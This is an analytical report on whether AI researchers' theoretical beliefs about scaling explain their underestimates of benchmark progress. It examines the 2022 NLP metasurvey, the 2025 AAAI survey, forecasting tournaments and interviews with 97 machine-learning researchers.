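# Do AI researchers' theoretical beliefs explain their capability forecasts? The evidence

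## The question and the evidence that could answer it

Neural networks are programs that learn from examples by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers, called parameters. Since the late 2010s, researchers have improved the networks that handle language largely by scaling, which means adding parameters, text and computing power while keeping broadly the same methods. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2 from the year before, and a very similar design. Researchers have argued ever since about whether scaling can produce reasoning, or anything that deserves to be called understanding. Scaling scepticism is the view that scaling alone will not produce these abilities. This view does not by itself imply when AI will reach any particular capability.

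In 2022 some form of this scepticism was common among specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of several hundred of them. Only 17% of those who took a side agreed that scaled-up versions of existing techniques would be enough to solve any important practical problem in the field. Forecasts from about the same time were too low. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned predictions for several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems that developers use to score their systems. For MATH, a benchmark of problems from mathematics contests, the forecasters expected a best score of 12.7% by the middle of 2022, but the best system reached 50.3%. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt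 (2023) judged that the forecasters had done poorly, with the true result far out in the upper tail of their predictions.

The two findings concern different people, so although they suggest that people expected slow progress because their theories implied the method would stall, they don't establish it. That explanation may be right. But the survey respondents had written recent papers in computational linguistics, while the forecasters were participants on Hypermind, a crowd-forecasting platform, in a contest that asked them for scores, not for opinions about scaling. Using one group's beliefs and another group's errors to explain how individuals reasoned is an ecological inference, which can mislead. For example, a town with many doctors may also have many sick people, but it doesn't follow that the doctors are sick.

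### Four links between a belief and a collective error

The claim that sceptical theory made the forecasts too slow bundles together four smaller claims, any of which can fail while the rest hold:

1. A person holds the belief before the result is known.
2. People who hold it forecast more slowly than people who do not.
3. The belief produces the slower forecast and does not merely accompany it.
4. Enough forecasters hold it, and it slows them by enough, to move the group's combined number.

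Whether people hold the belief is the easiest to check, since one can ask them, but their answers depend heavily on the wording. The statement that Michael and colleagues used makes a strong claim, that existing techniques would suffice for every important application, given the computing power and data that could come to exist this century. A researcher can reject that and still expect a model to pass a hard mathematics test next year. A survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in 2025, asked instead about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a general-purpose system that matches or surpasses human thinking. Landymore, in *Tip the Scales*, reports for the news site Futurism that 76% of the survey's 475 respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Those respondents could also still expect fast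 progress on any particular test.

Whether sceptics forecast slower progress is a question about correlation. A correlation coefficient measures how closely two quantities go together, on a scale from −1 to +1. At +1 the people who rank highest on one also rank highest on the other, at 0 there is no tendency either way, and at −1 the order reverses. In the survey by Michael and colleagues, respondents who thought a text-only model could understand language also tended to think scaling would solve the field's problems, with a coefficient of +0.30. This tendency is real but loose, with the ranking on one answer accounting for about 9% (0.30 squared) of the variation in the ranking on the other.

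Both of those answers are beliefs, however, and this report's question needs a coefficient connecting a belief with a capability forecast, meaning a prediction, with a date or a probability, that a system will reach a stated score or do a stated task. The 2022 survey contains no such forecasts, so it cannot provide that coefficient. Its closest questions are about whether funding and jobs in the field will fall by half within ten or thirty years, and whether one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 will draw on linguistics or cognitive science.

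We also can't assume the sign of the missing coefficient. Many surveys ask for the arrival date of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A person who thinks test scores are a poor guide to real ability may expect HLMI late and still forecast fast-rising scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, an analysis of a survey in which volunteers predicted that year's results, gives a real example. Eli Lifland, who expects AGI soon, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away, differ largely over how much benchmarks reveal about the progress still needed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under human direction, adds that people with similar training,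 in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. Something other than information therefore separates them, but it need not be a theory of scaling.

Even if sceptics did forecast lower, something else could have caused both their scepticism and their low forecasts, such as their training or outdated information. Outdated information distorted at least one set of forecasts. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters (generalists with a proven record in forecasting contests) competed alongside invited domain experts. In the first round, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55%. Steinhardt traces this to Minerva, a Google language model that raised the record from 7% to 50% at about the time those estimates were due. He notes that the experts may have done better simply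 because they had heard of Minerva in time. A reader who saw only the two groups' numbers might well have credited the experts with a better theory.

The remaining claim concerns the aggregate forecast, the single number that summarises a group's answers. It is usually the median, the middle value when the answers are sorted from lowest to highest. If three people say 2030, 2035 and 2090, the median is 2035, and it stays at 2035 if the third person changes her answer to 2900. In contests where each person assigns probabilities to a range of outcomes, organisers often take each forecaster's midpoint and then the median of those midpoints, as in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The median depends on how many forecasts fall on either side of it and hardly at all on how far away they are, so a belief that a tenth of the group holds will move it very little, however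 extreme the forecasts that go with it.

### Disagreement and shared error

Even a belief that passes all the earlier tests may explain very little of a forecasting error that a whole group shares. Suppose four people forecast the best score on a test a year ahead. Ana and Ben doubt scaling and forecast 10% and 14%, while Chen and Dora believe in it and forecast 18% and 22%. A year later, the best system scores 56%.

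The forecasters' beliefs about scaling explain most of the differences among their forecasts, but very little of why the forecasts were too low. The doubters average 12% and the believers 20%, a difference that accounts for four fifths of the variance among the four forecasts (a correlation of about 0.89). The median of the four is 16%, which is forty points too low. If Ana and Ben had believed in scaling and forecast 18% and 22% as the others did, the median would have been 20%, which is still thirty-six points too low and reduces the error by only a tenth.

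The arithmetic behind this is general. Write fᵢ for the forecast of person i, f̄ for the average of all n forecasts, and y for the result. Then

(1/n) Σ (fᵢ − y)² = (f̄ − y)² + (1/n) Σ (fᵢ − f̄)²

The left side is the average squared error. The right side is the square of the shared error, which is the error of the group's average forecast, plus the disagreement, which is the spread of individual forecasts around that average. In the example, 1,620 = 1,600 + 20, and belief accounts for 16 of the 20. The correlation between belief and forecast depends only on the disagreement. Adding thirty points to all four forecasts would leave the correlation at 0.89 but reduce the shared error from forty points to ten.

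Doubt can still explain most of a forecasting error. If Chen and Dora had instead forecast 48% and 52%, and Ana and Ben had forecast the same as before, the median would be 31%, which is 25 points too low. If the doubters had forecast like the believers, it would be only six points too low. Doubt would explain about three quarters of the error, though the correlation would rise only from 0.89 to 0.99. In real data, the useful figure is therefore how close the people without the doubt came to the result.

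Real forecasts contain both disagreement between forecasters and error they share, in varying proportions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the AI results that later occurred on four tests, and domain experts gave 24.6%. The experts did better, but they also thought the results unlikely. Four results are limited evidence, because events with a one-in-four chance happen fairly often and all four tests depended on the same run of AI progress, so they are not independent failures. Still, the two groups differed by about fifteen points, and most of the surprise was common to both. A recent panel looks similar. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert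 expected a best score of 14% in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of programming skill, but a model had reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The panelists also disagreed substantially with one another.

The survey that Epoch AI analysed contains an opposite case in FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. Respondents who expected HLMI early forecast higher scores than those who expected it late. But the median forecast across all respondents was 40% and the result was 40.7%, so there was almost no shared error for any theory to explain.

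### What a decisive study would need

A study that could answer this question would first ask AI researchers what they believe about scaling, preferably with the questions worded in several ways. It would then ask the same people for dated forecasts on named benchmarks and, once those dates had passed, score the forecasts against the results.

It matters whether beliefs were recorded before the results were known, because people revise their theories, and their memory of them, once they know what happened. The survey by Michael and colleagues ran in May and June 2022, just before the jump on MATH became public, so its answers are free of hindsight about that result at least.

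The evidence also has to follow the same people over time, which repeated surveys seldom do. The research group AI Impacts asked authors from two large machine-learning conferences the same questions in 2016 and 2022, but only 45 of the 740 respondents in 2022 had also answered in 2016, according to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*. The median may shift between two such rounds because people changed their minds or because different people answered.

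The forecasts have to be formal. In 2022 Steinhardt's impression was that experts had underpredicted progress even more than the contest's forecasters had. A year later, using written probabilities, he found that the experts had done rather well, better than the generalists. He suspects that some of the change came from selection, since experts who bother to register a forecast may be the better ones, and some from effort, since his earlier impression rested on hallway conversations, while the later forecasts were numerical and carried a small monetary reward.

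The form of the question must also be the same for everyone being compared. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gives an aggregate forecast of 29 years until HLMI among respondents who were given a probability and asked for a number of years, and 46 years among those who were given a number of years and asked for a probability. This 17-year gap arose without any difference in theory. If sceptics and believers happened to receive different versions, an effect of wording could be mistaken for an effect of belief.

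The most popular forecast, the date of HLMI, can't be scored yet. Sarma and colleagues note that the median date in a large 2023 survey was 2047, and they count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Forecasts of benchmark results one or two years ahead are narrower, but they can be scored.

Such a study would test whether sceptics forecast slower progress and how far they pulled the median down. It would not by itself establish that their beliefs caused the difference. To establish that, the organisers would have to do more, such as showing a random half of the participants new evidence about scaling and then asking everyone to forecast again. The first three parts would take little effort. With the 327 respondents that Michael and colleagues analysed, any correlation beyond ±0.11 is statistically significant, so one added page of forecasting questions would have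 been enough to detect even a weak connection.

Nobody added that page. The table sets out which of the three parts each body of evidence contains.

| Evidence | Who took part | Belief about scaling | Dated forecasts by the same people | Later scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of 2022, Michael and colleagues | 327 NLP researchers | Yes | No | No |
| Survey published in 2025, Landymore | 475 AI researchers | Yes | None reported | No |
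| Interviews of early 2022 | 97 machine-learning researchers | In part, as reasons given in conversation | Broad ranges of years | No |
| Survey of 2022, AI Impacts | 740 machine-learning authors | Not directly | Yes | Not for HLMI |
| Benchmark contest from 2021, Steinhardt | Hypermind forecasters | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tournament of 2022, Forecasting Research Institute | 169 domain experts and superforecasters | None reported | Yes | Yes, for 38 of 172 questions so far |
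| Survey on 2025, Epoch AI | 421 volunteers | Only a date for HLMI | Yes | Yes |
| Expert panel, Forecasting Research Institute | Experts and superforecasters | None reported | Yes | In part |
| Public predictions | Individual named researchers | Often, in their own words | Sometimes | Case by case |

No known study has all three parts for NLP researchers. Researchers who recorded their views on scaling gave no forecasts that could be scored, and nobody asked the forecasters who do have scores about scaling in a form that allows a comparison.

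The survey on 2025 comes nearest to answering the question, because the same 421 people gave both a general view of the future and predictions whose outcomes are now known. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate. If the groups were equally skilled, chance would produce a gap in accuracy as large as the observed one about four times in ten. The participants were mostly newcomers recruited on X and through a newsletter, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030, so they don't represent the sceptical academics of 2022 well. A date for HLMI is also a forecast rather than a theoretical belief. One respondent may choose 2045 because she thinks scaling will stop working, and another because he thinks scaling will work but robots will take decades to build.

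## Researchers' beliefs about scaling in the surveys of 2022 and 2025

The NLP Community Metasurvey, by Michael and colleagues, is the fullest record of what NLP researchers believed about scaling in 2022. Respondents agreed or disagreed with a series of statements and guessed what share of their colleagues would agree with each one. The guesses are useful because a forecaster may rely on what she takes to be the consensus as well as on her own opinion.

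### Who answered in 2022

Michael and colleagues aimed to survey active researchers, defined as people with at least two papers in the previous three years at the venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional body. About 6,300 people met that definition. Of the 480 complete responses, 327 came from this group, so the published results are based on about 5% of it.

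Those 327 people were not a random 5% sample. More than a third had heard of the survey on Twitter, and about three quarters used Twitter to follow or discuss the field. The organisers also emailed ACL members, handed out flyers at the ACL's 2022 conference in Dublin and wrote personally to 568 prolific authors. Of the respondents, 73% worked in academia and 22% in industry. The United States accounted for 58% of respondents but 35% of ACL members, while Asia and the Pacific accounted for 8% of respondents and 26% of members.

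Among respondents in the United States, 61% agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language, compared with 31% of those in Europe. Men agreed more often than women, by 58% to 37%. Because Americans were overrepresented, their answers probably raised the overall figure, which was 51%. If 61% of Americans and 51% of all respondents agreed, then about 37% of respondents living elsewhere did. As a rough correction, giving Americans the weight they have among ACL members would lower the overall figure to about 45%.

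Michael and colleagues decided against corrections of this kind. ACL members are not quite the same population as active authors, and the few respondents in Asia would have had to represent a very large group they may not resemble. So 45% is not a better estimate than 51%, but the gap suggests that a sample with a different make-up could have shown a modest sceptical majority instead of an even split.

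Group differences like these are also poor predictors of what an individual researcher thinks. The United States and Europe differed by thirty points, but the correlation between living in the United States and agreeing with the statement was only +0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Across the whole survey, the strongest correlation between any demographic trait and any opinion was −0.25, between working in industry and the view that private firms have too much influence. Country, gender and employer may well still influence both beliefs and forecasts.

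### What the respondents agreed with

Respondents chose between "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" and "disagree", with no neutral option. The instructions told them to pick a side even if they leaned only slightly. Those who couldn't choose could answer that they were insufficiently informed, that the question was ill-posed, or that they preferred not to say. The percentages below exclude these answers, which made up at most a fifth of the responses to any statement and less than a tenth for three quarters of the statements.

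The table gives the statements most directly relevant to scaling, with their key words quoted. The last column is the average of respondents' guesses about their colleagues.

| Statement | Agreed | Guessed |
|---|---|---|
| "Scaled-up implementations of established existing techniques" will be enough to "practically solve any important real-world problem or application in NLP" | 17% | 47% |
| Representations of language structure "grounded in linguistic theory" will be necessary for some important problems | 50% | 38% |
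| "Expert-designed strong inductive biases" will be necessary for some important problems | 51% | 37% |
| Recent large-scale modelling has produced "significant steps toward the development of AGI" | 57% | 57% |
| "Some generative model trained only on text" could "understand natural language in some non-trivial sense" | 51% | 49% |
| The same, for a model that also has images or sensor data | 67% | 60% |
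| Text-only benchmarks can, in principle, measure how well a model understands language | 36% | 47% |
| The field "focuses too much on scaling up machine learning models" | 72% | 58% |

Inductive biases are assumptions that designers build into a system to steer what it learns. The statement gave universal grammar and symbolic systems as examples.

Respondents overestimated agreement with the scaling statement by thirty points, the largest gap in the survey between what researchers thought their colleagues believed and what those colleagues reported. Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of ever-larger models had given a false impression of the field. The gap is evidence against the idea that researchers made slow forecasts because they adjusted towards the consensus they perceived, since that would have moved their forecasts towards more faith in scaling than they had themselves.

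The share of respondents who count as sceptics depends heavily on the statement used to classify them. In a single sitting, 83% of the same respondents rejected the scaling statement, 72% agreed that the field focuses too much on scale, 49% denied that a text-only model could understand language, and 43% denied that recent work was a significant step towards AGI.

The scaling statement is very strong, so rejecting it commits a respondent to little. The statement about understanding is weak, since it claims only that some text-only model, given enough data and computing power, could understand language in some nontrivial sense. Rejecting it means believing that no amount of text and hardware would be enough, which is much closer to true scaling scepticism. About half of the respondents rejected it, and their forecasts would be the most interesting to have.

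The people who rejected the scaling statement also did not share a theory of what was missing. If 83% of respondents rejected it and 50% thought linguistic structure necessary, then at least about a third thought scale insufficient without thinking that linguistics would supply the rest. They may have expected it to come from better learning algorithms, from images and robots, or from something nobody had yet proposed.

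### How loosely the beliefs fit together

Michael and colleagues measured the correlation between answers to each pair of statements using Spearman's coefficient, which compares rankings rather than raw answers. They placed non-answers at the middle of the scale, but leaving them out produced nearly identical results.

Answers to the statement about text-only understanding best predicted answers to the others. Respondents who agreed with it were somewhat more likely to accept the scaling statement (+0.30) and more likely to see recent work as progress towards AGI (+0.42). They were less likely to think linguistic structure necessary (−0.38) or the field too focused on scale (−0.35). These associations are all in the expected direction, and Michael and colleagues describe the pattern as two positions, the "LM optimist" and the "LM pessimist", where LM stands for language model.

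With a coefficient of 0.42, the ranking on one question accounts for only about 18% (0.42 squared) of the variation in the ranking on the other. For the necessity of linguistic structure, the figure is 14%.

Suppose that both answers were a plain yes or no, that 51% of researchers said a text-only model could understand language and 57% saw progress towards AGI, and that the correlation between the two answers was 0.42. Then about 77% of those who said yes to understanding would also see progress towards AGI, against about 36% of those who said no. Guessing a researcher's view on progress from their view on understanding would be right about 71% of the time, compared with 57% for always guessing yes.

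However, the two beliefs could be more tightly linked than the raw correlation of 0.42 suggests, though hardly so tightly that they amount to one belief. A single answer on a four-point scale is a noisy measure of what a person thinks, and noise pulls correlations towards zero. The standard correction divides the correlation by the reliability of the measurements, which is the share of the variation in answers that reflects a stable opinion. If that share were 70% for both statements, the underlying correlation would be 0.42 / 0.70 = 0.60, and one belief would account for 36% of the variation in the other. The true reliability is unknown because Michael and colleagues put each statement to each person only once.

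These figures give a rough idea of how strong the link between a belief about scaling and a dated forecast might be, which nobody has measured. The strongest link in the survey between statements on different topics was +0.43, between the view that private firms have too much influence and the view that the field focuses too much on scale. It would be somewhat surprising if a researcher's opinion of scaling predicted her forecast for a mathematics benchmark much better than it predicted her opinions on related questions in her own field.

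Michael and colleagues also looked for camps using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted mix of answers on which respondents differ most, then the mix on which they differ most once the first is removed, and so on. They included 101 features, covering both opinions and demographic traits. The largest component, which they named "Scaling Maximalism", explained 11.7% of the variance. If all the features had been unrelated and equally variable, each component would have explained about 1%, so respondents did divide over scale. However, it took 34 components to explain 80% of the variance. Michael and colleagues conclude that it would be difficult to sort researchers into a few opposing camps without losing a great deal of disagreement inside each one.

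The five items most strongly tied to the "Scaling Maximalism" component are agreement that text-only models could understand language, agreement that multimodal models could, lack of concern about the carbon footprint of training, comfort with the field's focus on scale, and doubt that linguistic structure is necessary. The scaling statement is not among them, probably because most respondents rejected it and it therefore did little to distinguish them.

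The view that recent work is moving towards AGI and the view that AGI matters are both among the leading items of a separate component, "Concern about Fast Progress", which explains 5.5% of the variance. The method makes its components uncorrelated, so opinions about the speed of progress varied at least partly independently of opinions about scale. The separation is incomplete, given the coefficient of +0.42 above, but a researcher's view on scaling did not reliably indicate whether they thought the field was moving quickly.

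### The statements that come close to a forecast

The metasurvey asked for no dated capability forecasts, but a few of its questions did concern the future:

- Within ten years, 30% expected an "NLP winter", in which funding and jobs fall by at least half, though only 7% agreed outright and the rest weakly. Within thirty years, 62% expected one.
- On the sources of future systems, 61% thought it likely that at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 would take clear inspiration from specific results of the past fifty years in linguistics or cognitive science. The average guess was 42%.
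- On industry and academia, 82% thought that the most-cited papers of the next ten years were more likely to come from industry. A figure in the published version of the paper puts the share at 86%.
- Asked which area would produce the most influential advances of the next ten years, 33% chose "problem formulation and task design". It was the most popular answer, although respondents had expected "hardware and data scaling" to be.

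None of these questions can be fully scored by October 2026. The ten-year questions run until the middle of 2032 and the thirty-year one until 2052. A collapse in funding could prove those who expected an AI winter right early, but those who did not expect one can be proved right only at the end of the period. The question about linguistics is due in 2030. Someone could already keep a running count of the most-cited papers since 2022, but many papers have authors from both industry and universities, and the count would not measure what AI systems can do.

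Most of these items will be poor evidence about how fast researchers expected progress to be, even once their dates arrive. For example, Michael and colleagues point out that respondents may have expected a winter because innovation will stall, because a few rich companies will monopolise the work, or because NLP will stop being separate from the rest of AI. A researcher with the last reason in mind could agree that a winter is coming because she expects very rapid progress.

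The question about linguistics and cognitive science is the best of them, because the belief and the prediction are nearly the same. Somebody who thinks that theories of language are needed would expect leading systems to use them. Michael and colleagues found the 61% surprising, since even the most-cited systems of 2022 seemed not to meet the description. Those systems took little more from cognitive science than loose versions of neurons, attention and tokens (the fragments into which a model breaks up text), and these ideas are much more than fifty years old. If no system in the top five of 2030 meets the description either, a theoretical commitment will have led many researchers to a wrong prediction. That prediction would be about which ideas leading systems would use, however, and a researcher could get it wrong while accurately predicting how soon models would solve contest mathematics.

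### From rejecting the statement to expecting slow progress

The metasurvey's most often cited result is the 17%. Because of how the statement was worded, this figure does not imply that the other 83% of language researchers expected slow progress.

To accept the statement, a respondent had to believe that scaling would handle *any* important application, so one exception is enough to reject it. A researcher might think there are twenty important applications and give scaled-up existing methods a 95% chance of solving each. If the chances are independent, the probability of solving all twenty is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. This researcher should disagree with the statement despite being very optimistic about scaling. Real applications are not independent, since a method that fails at one is more likely to fail at others, and that would raise the 36%. But a claim about every application will always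 look less likely than a claim about a typical one.

The statement also restricts the methods to "established existing techniques". A researcher who expected somebody to invent a much better training method the following year would have to disagree, even if she forecast faster progress than anyone else. In the 2023 version of their paper, Michael and colleagues observe that scaling up training data had continued to bring gains since the survey, but that the best models also relied on newer techniques. Their example is Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from feedback based on a written list of principles. So the rapid progress after the survey doesn't show that the 83% were wrong to reject the statement.

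The statement also sets a time limit, the end of the century. A respondent could agree while expecting the result in 2090, so agreement is as poor a guide as disagreement to how soon they expect it.

About half of the respondents who rejected the scaling statement, and possibly more, thought that the field had recently moved significantly closer to AGI. If 57% of all respondents saw recent work as a significant step towards AGI and only 17% accepted the scaling statement, then at least 40% must have seen progress while rejecting the statement, which is nearly half of the 83% who rejected it. That minimum would apply if everyone who accepted the statement also saw progress. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 47% of all respondents (57% of 83%) would have seen progress while rejecting the statement.

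The 40% is approximate, because different people took no side on each statement. If a tenth of the respondents had taken no side on each, the minimum possible overlap would drop to about a quarter of the whole sample. The overlap would be that small only if everyone without an opinion on scaling were among those who saw progress, which is unlikely. Seeing recent work as a step towards AGI is also a judgement about the past, and somebody can think that a big step has just been taken but the next one is far off. The overlap does show that many respondents who rejected the scaling statement were still impressed by what scaling had done.

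Rejecting the understanding statement is an unreliable sign of low expectations, even though the statement is less extreme, because some of the disagreement is about what "understand" means. Michael and colleagues deliberately gave no definition and asked respondents to use the word as they thought the community should. Many complained that this made the questions harder to answer, though only 3% to 5% called any of them ill-posed.

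More important for forecasts, only 36% thought text-only benchmarks could measure understanding even in principle. The other 64% could expect a model to score 90% on a text-only test such as MATH without thinking it understood anything.

Michael and colleagues think the answers are best read as "something between objective beliefs and signaling behavior". Respondents may agree or disagree with a strongly worded statement to show where they stand relative to what they take to be received wisdom, or because they identify with a known camp or dislike it. Michael and colleagues chose strong wording on purpose, to locate people in existing controversies. They also note that the people who would attack an opinion are not exactly the people who would defend its opposite, so a statement that scaling will *not* solve every important problem might not have drawn 83% agreement. They considered showing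 different respondents different versions of each statement to measure this effect, but decided that it would complicate the analysis too much.

This caveat applies more strongly to the scaling statement than to most, because respondents thought that nearly half of their colleagues believed it. A researcher who felt surrounded by enthusiasts for scale had a reason to click "disagree" in protest, and doing so had no consequences for her. She has a reason to set the protest aside when she makes a dated forecast that somebody will later score, especially for money.

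Researchers who rejected the scaling statement probably forecast somewhat slower progress on average than those who accepted it, since doubts about language models tended to go with doubts about progress. The survey does not show whether the difference was large, but the overlaps in its results suggest that many individual sceptics were not pessimists.

### The AAAI survey of 2025

The other large record of researchers' views on scaling comes from a panel on the future of AI research that Francesca Rossi convened as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), the panel's 24 experienced researchers worked on 17 topics between the summer of 2024 and the spring of 2025. They also surveyed the association's wider community on these topics, and 475 people responded.

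In AAAI (2025), about 67% of respondents gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate research environment, and about a fifth were students. North America accounted for 53% of them, Asia for 20% and Europe for 19%. Most listed AI as a primary field, but some worked in neuroscience, medicine, philosophy, economics and other subjects. They are a broader and less precisely defined group than the authors surveyed in 2022.

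Press accounts reported that 76% of respondents doubted that scaling would produce AGI, but they have tended to simplify the finding. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, presents it as a finding about language models, although the question covered current AI approaches in general.

Such a percentage also covers only the people who answered questions on that topic. Respondents chose their topics, and many skipped most of them. According to AAAI, slightly over 55% (about 260 people) answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% (about 150) answered those on embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through a physical body such as a robot. The chapter on embodied AI warns that its respondents selected themselves. For another chapter, *AI Perception vs. Reality*, 36% (about 170) answered the questions.

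So the 76% need not describe all 475 respondents. If between 31% and 55% of them answered the questions on AGI, as with these other topics, then about 110 to 200 people gave the sceptical answer, or 24% to 42% of everyone who took part. More people may have answered the questions on AGI than those on robots, and the people who skipped the AGI questions may have held the same views as those who answered. But people who choose to answer questions about AGI probably have stronger opinions about it than people who skip them.

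Another question in the survey comes closer to a theory of what scaling lacks. AAAI asked for the minimum percentage of symbolic AI techniques, the older approach in which programs manipulate explicit symbols according to logical rules, needed to reach human-level reasoning. Of those who answered, 61.8% put it at 50% or more. On its face, this is a strong theoretical commitment, since the leading language models of the time consisted almost entirely of learned parameters.

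The breakdown of answers weakens this finding. The published shares are 24.8% for "75% or more" and 38.2% for "25% or below". The 38.2% and the 61.8% add up to 100%, so nobody answered between 25% and 50%. Respondents evidently chose from steps of 25 points, and 37% of them chose 50%, which counts towards the 61.8%. Somebody who had no idea, or who simply thought that both kinds of method would matter, would naturally pick 50%. Only about a quarter thought that symbolic techniques would have to make up most of the system.

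It is also unclear what a percentage of techniques measures, since it could mean lines of code, computing time or importance. A neural network that writes a proof and passes it to a conventional program for checking might count as 5% symbolic to one person and 50% to another. Respondents also defined reasoning fairly loosely. Only 37.4% required that its results be guaranteed correct, and 23.7% that it use a formal system and a solver. Integrating learning with reasoning methods was rated very important by 76.9%, which seems to reflect a wish for a combined approach more than a belief that neural networks were about to stall.

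Like the metasurvey, these questions did not cover timing. A respondent could think scaling current approaches was very unlikely to produce AGI and still expect new approaches to produce it within five years. The panel members who wrote the chapter on reasoning argue for such approaches. They call the results of large language models "quite remarkable so far" but object that the models' reasoning comes without guarantees, and they point to active research on large reasoning models and on systems that combine neural and symbolic methods. Someone who fully shared their view could have forecast a steep rise in test scores.

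Doubts about how AI systems are tested may further weaken the link between researchers' theoretical beliefs and their capability forecasts. In the same survey, 75% of those who answered agreed that a lack of rigour in evaluating AI systems was holding back research. In 2022, 88% of the language researchers thought their field focused too much on optimising benchmark performance.

### Why the two surveys do not make a trend

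The AAAI survey alone can't show that scepticism among researchers was growing, as the technology news site TechSpot reported when the results appeared. A quick comparison with the metasurvey doesn't support that claim either. In 2022, 83% rejected the metasurvey's scaling statement, and in 2025, 76% doubted scaling in the AAAI survey, which would mean that scepticism had fallen by seven points.

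Neither reading is sound. The 2022 statement was about solving every important problem in language processing, while the 2025 question was about producing AGI, which some people consider a much more demanding standard and others consider ill-defined. Respondents in 2022 had to take a side, however slight their preference, while those in 2025 rated how likely something was. The populations also overlap only partly, since the metasurvey covered published authors in one subfield and the AAAI survey covered a community that spans all of AI and some other disciplines. Researchers in different subfields may have different expectations about the future.

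Chance could also account for some of the gap. With about 327 answers in one survey and 475 in the other, a seven-point difference would be a little larger than sampling error normally produces. If only 150 people had answered the later question, the difference would be within the normal range of sampling error. These comparisons assume that both groups were random samples, which they weren't.

The techniques in question had also changed. In the middle of 2022, "established existing techniques" meant, roughly, training a large network to predict text. By early 2025, "current AI approaches" also included models that companies had trained by trial and error to work through problems in long chains of reasoning. The current approach now included part of what a sceptic in 2022 might have said was missing. A researcher could have rejected both statements without changing her mind, and could have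 been right in 2022 and wrong in 2025. In 2023, Michael and colleagues wondered how far opinions had moved since their survey, now that OpenAI had released GPT-4 and some researchers were calling it a step towards AGI. To find out, someone would have to put the 2022 statements, word for word, to the same population again.

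## Interviews with 97 machine-learning researchers in early 2022

The surveys of 2022 and 2025 recorded researchers' beliefs but not their forecast dates. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers, asking for a date and often hearing the reasons for it. According to *Interviews*, the project's index page, 92 were chosen at random from the 2021 submissions to NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences. The other five came from outside recommendations.

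Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates explains in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* that the interviews focused on risks from advanced AI rather than on forecast dates. Gates presented some arguments for concern, and the researchers responded. Most interviewees were early in their careers. Their median age was about 30, and 38 were PhD students. About two thirds worked only in academia.

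Before asking about timing, Gates described a very general system, perhaps able to do every current human job, including those of a chief executive or a scientist. Gates then summarized ten years of progress, from AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, to GPT-3, and asked the researcher to suppose that money, talent, better algorithms and better hardware kept arriving at the same rate. Gates said existing methods might scale up to general systems, or the field might hit a limit and need a paradigm shift. The question was whether the researcher thought such a system would ever exist, however it came about, and if so when.

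Gates's phrase "regardless of how" separated the date from the dispute about scaling, so a researcher who doubted scaling could still name an early year. But the preamble had just raised the possibility of a limit, which made it natural to answer with an opinion about current methods. The interviews are therefore useful for showing how researchers connect a limit with a date, but less useful for estimating how many would have made the connection unprompted.

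### The dates they gave

Three quarters of the interviewees said at some point that such systems would arrive. Of these, 32% expected them within 50 years, 40% in 50 to 200 years and 18% later than that, while 28% gave a very wide range. The shares total more than 100% because some people gave more than one answer. Another 22% of the interviewees thought such systems would never arrive. The most common reason they gave was that they couldn't see it happening from current progress in AI.

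*AI Risk Discussions website*, the announcement that accompanied the published transcripts, credits Zi Cheng (Sam) Huang with labeling what people said, using labels such as "50 to 200 years", and Maheen Shermohammed with the quantitative analysis. Because 21 people had more than one timing label, Shermohammed also made a simplified version with one category per person. Anyone who had ever given a wide range went into the wide-range category, and everyone else went into the soonest period they had named.

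| Answer | Gave it at any point | Simplified, one per person |
|---|---|---|
| Within 50 years | 23 | 19 |
| 50 to 200 years | 29 | 24 |
| More than 200 years | 13 | 9 |
| Very wide range | 20 | 20 |
| Never | 30 | 21 |
| No classifiable answer | 4 | 4 |

Nine of the 30 people who said "never" also gave an estimate in years during the same conversation. Gates's team checked four of the nine and found that the estimate came later in the conversation than the "never", which suggests that the researchers were revising their view as they talked. A view that someone gives up within an hour is unlikely to be a settled theoretical commitment. The team had the impression that people who had not thought about the subject before were the most likely to revise.

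These answers can't show whether anyone underpredicted progress, because a 50-year period covers both 2025 and 2070, and no interviewee forecast a benchmark score. At most, the answers can show whether some kinds of researcher expected general AI later than others.

### The language researchers

No NLP researcher's forecast fell in the under-50-years category. This was true whether the team assigned people to fields by what they said about their work in the interview or by their websites and Google Scholar profiles. The two methods did not match closely, and the team thought the second was more accurate. There were at least 13 NLP researchers by the first method and 12 by the second.

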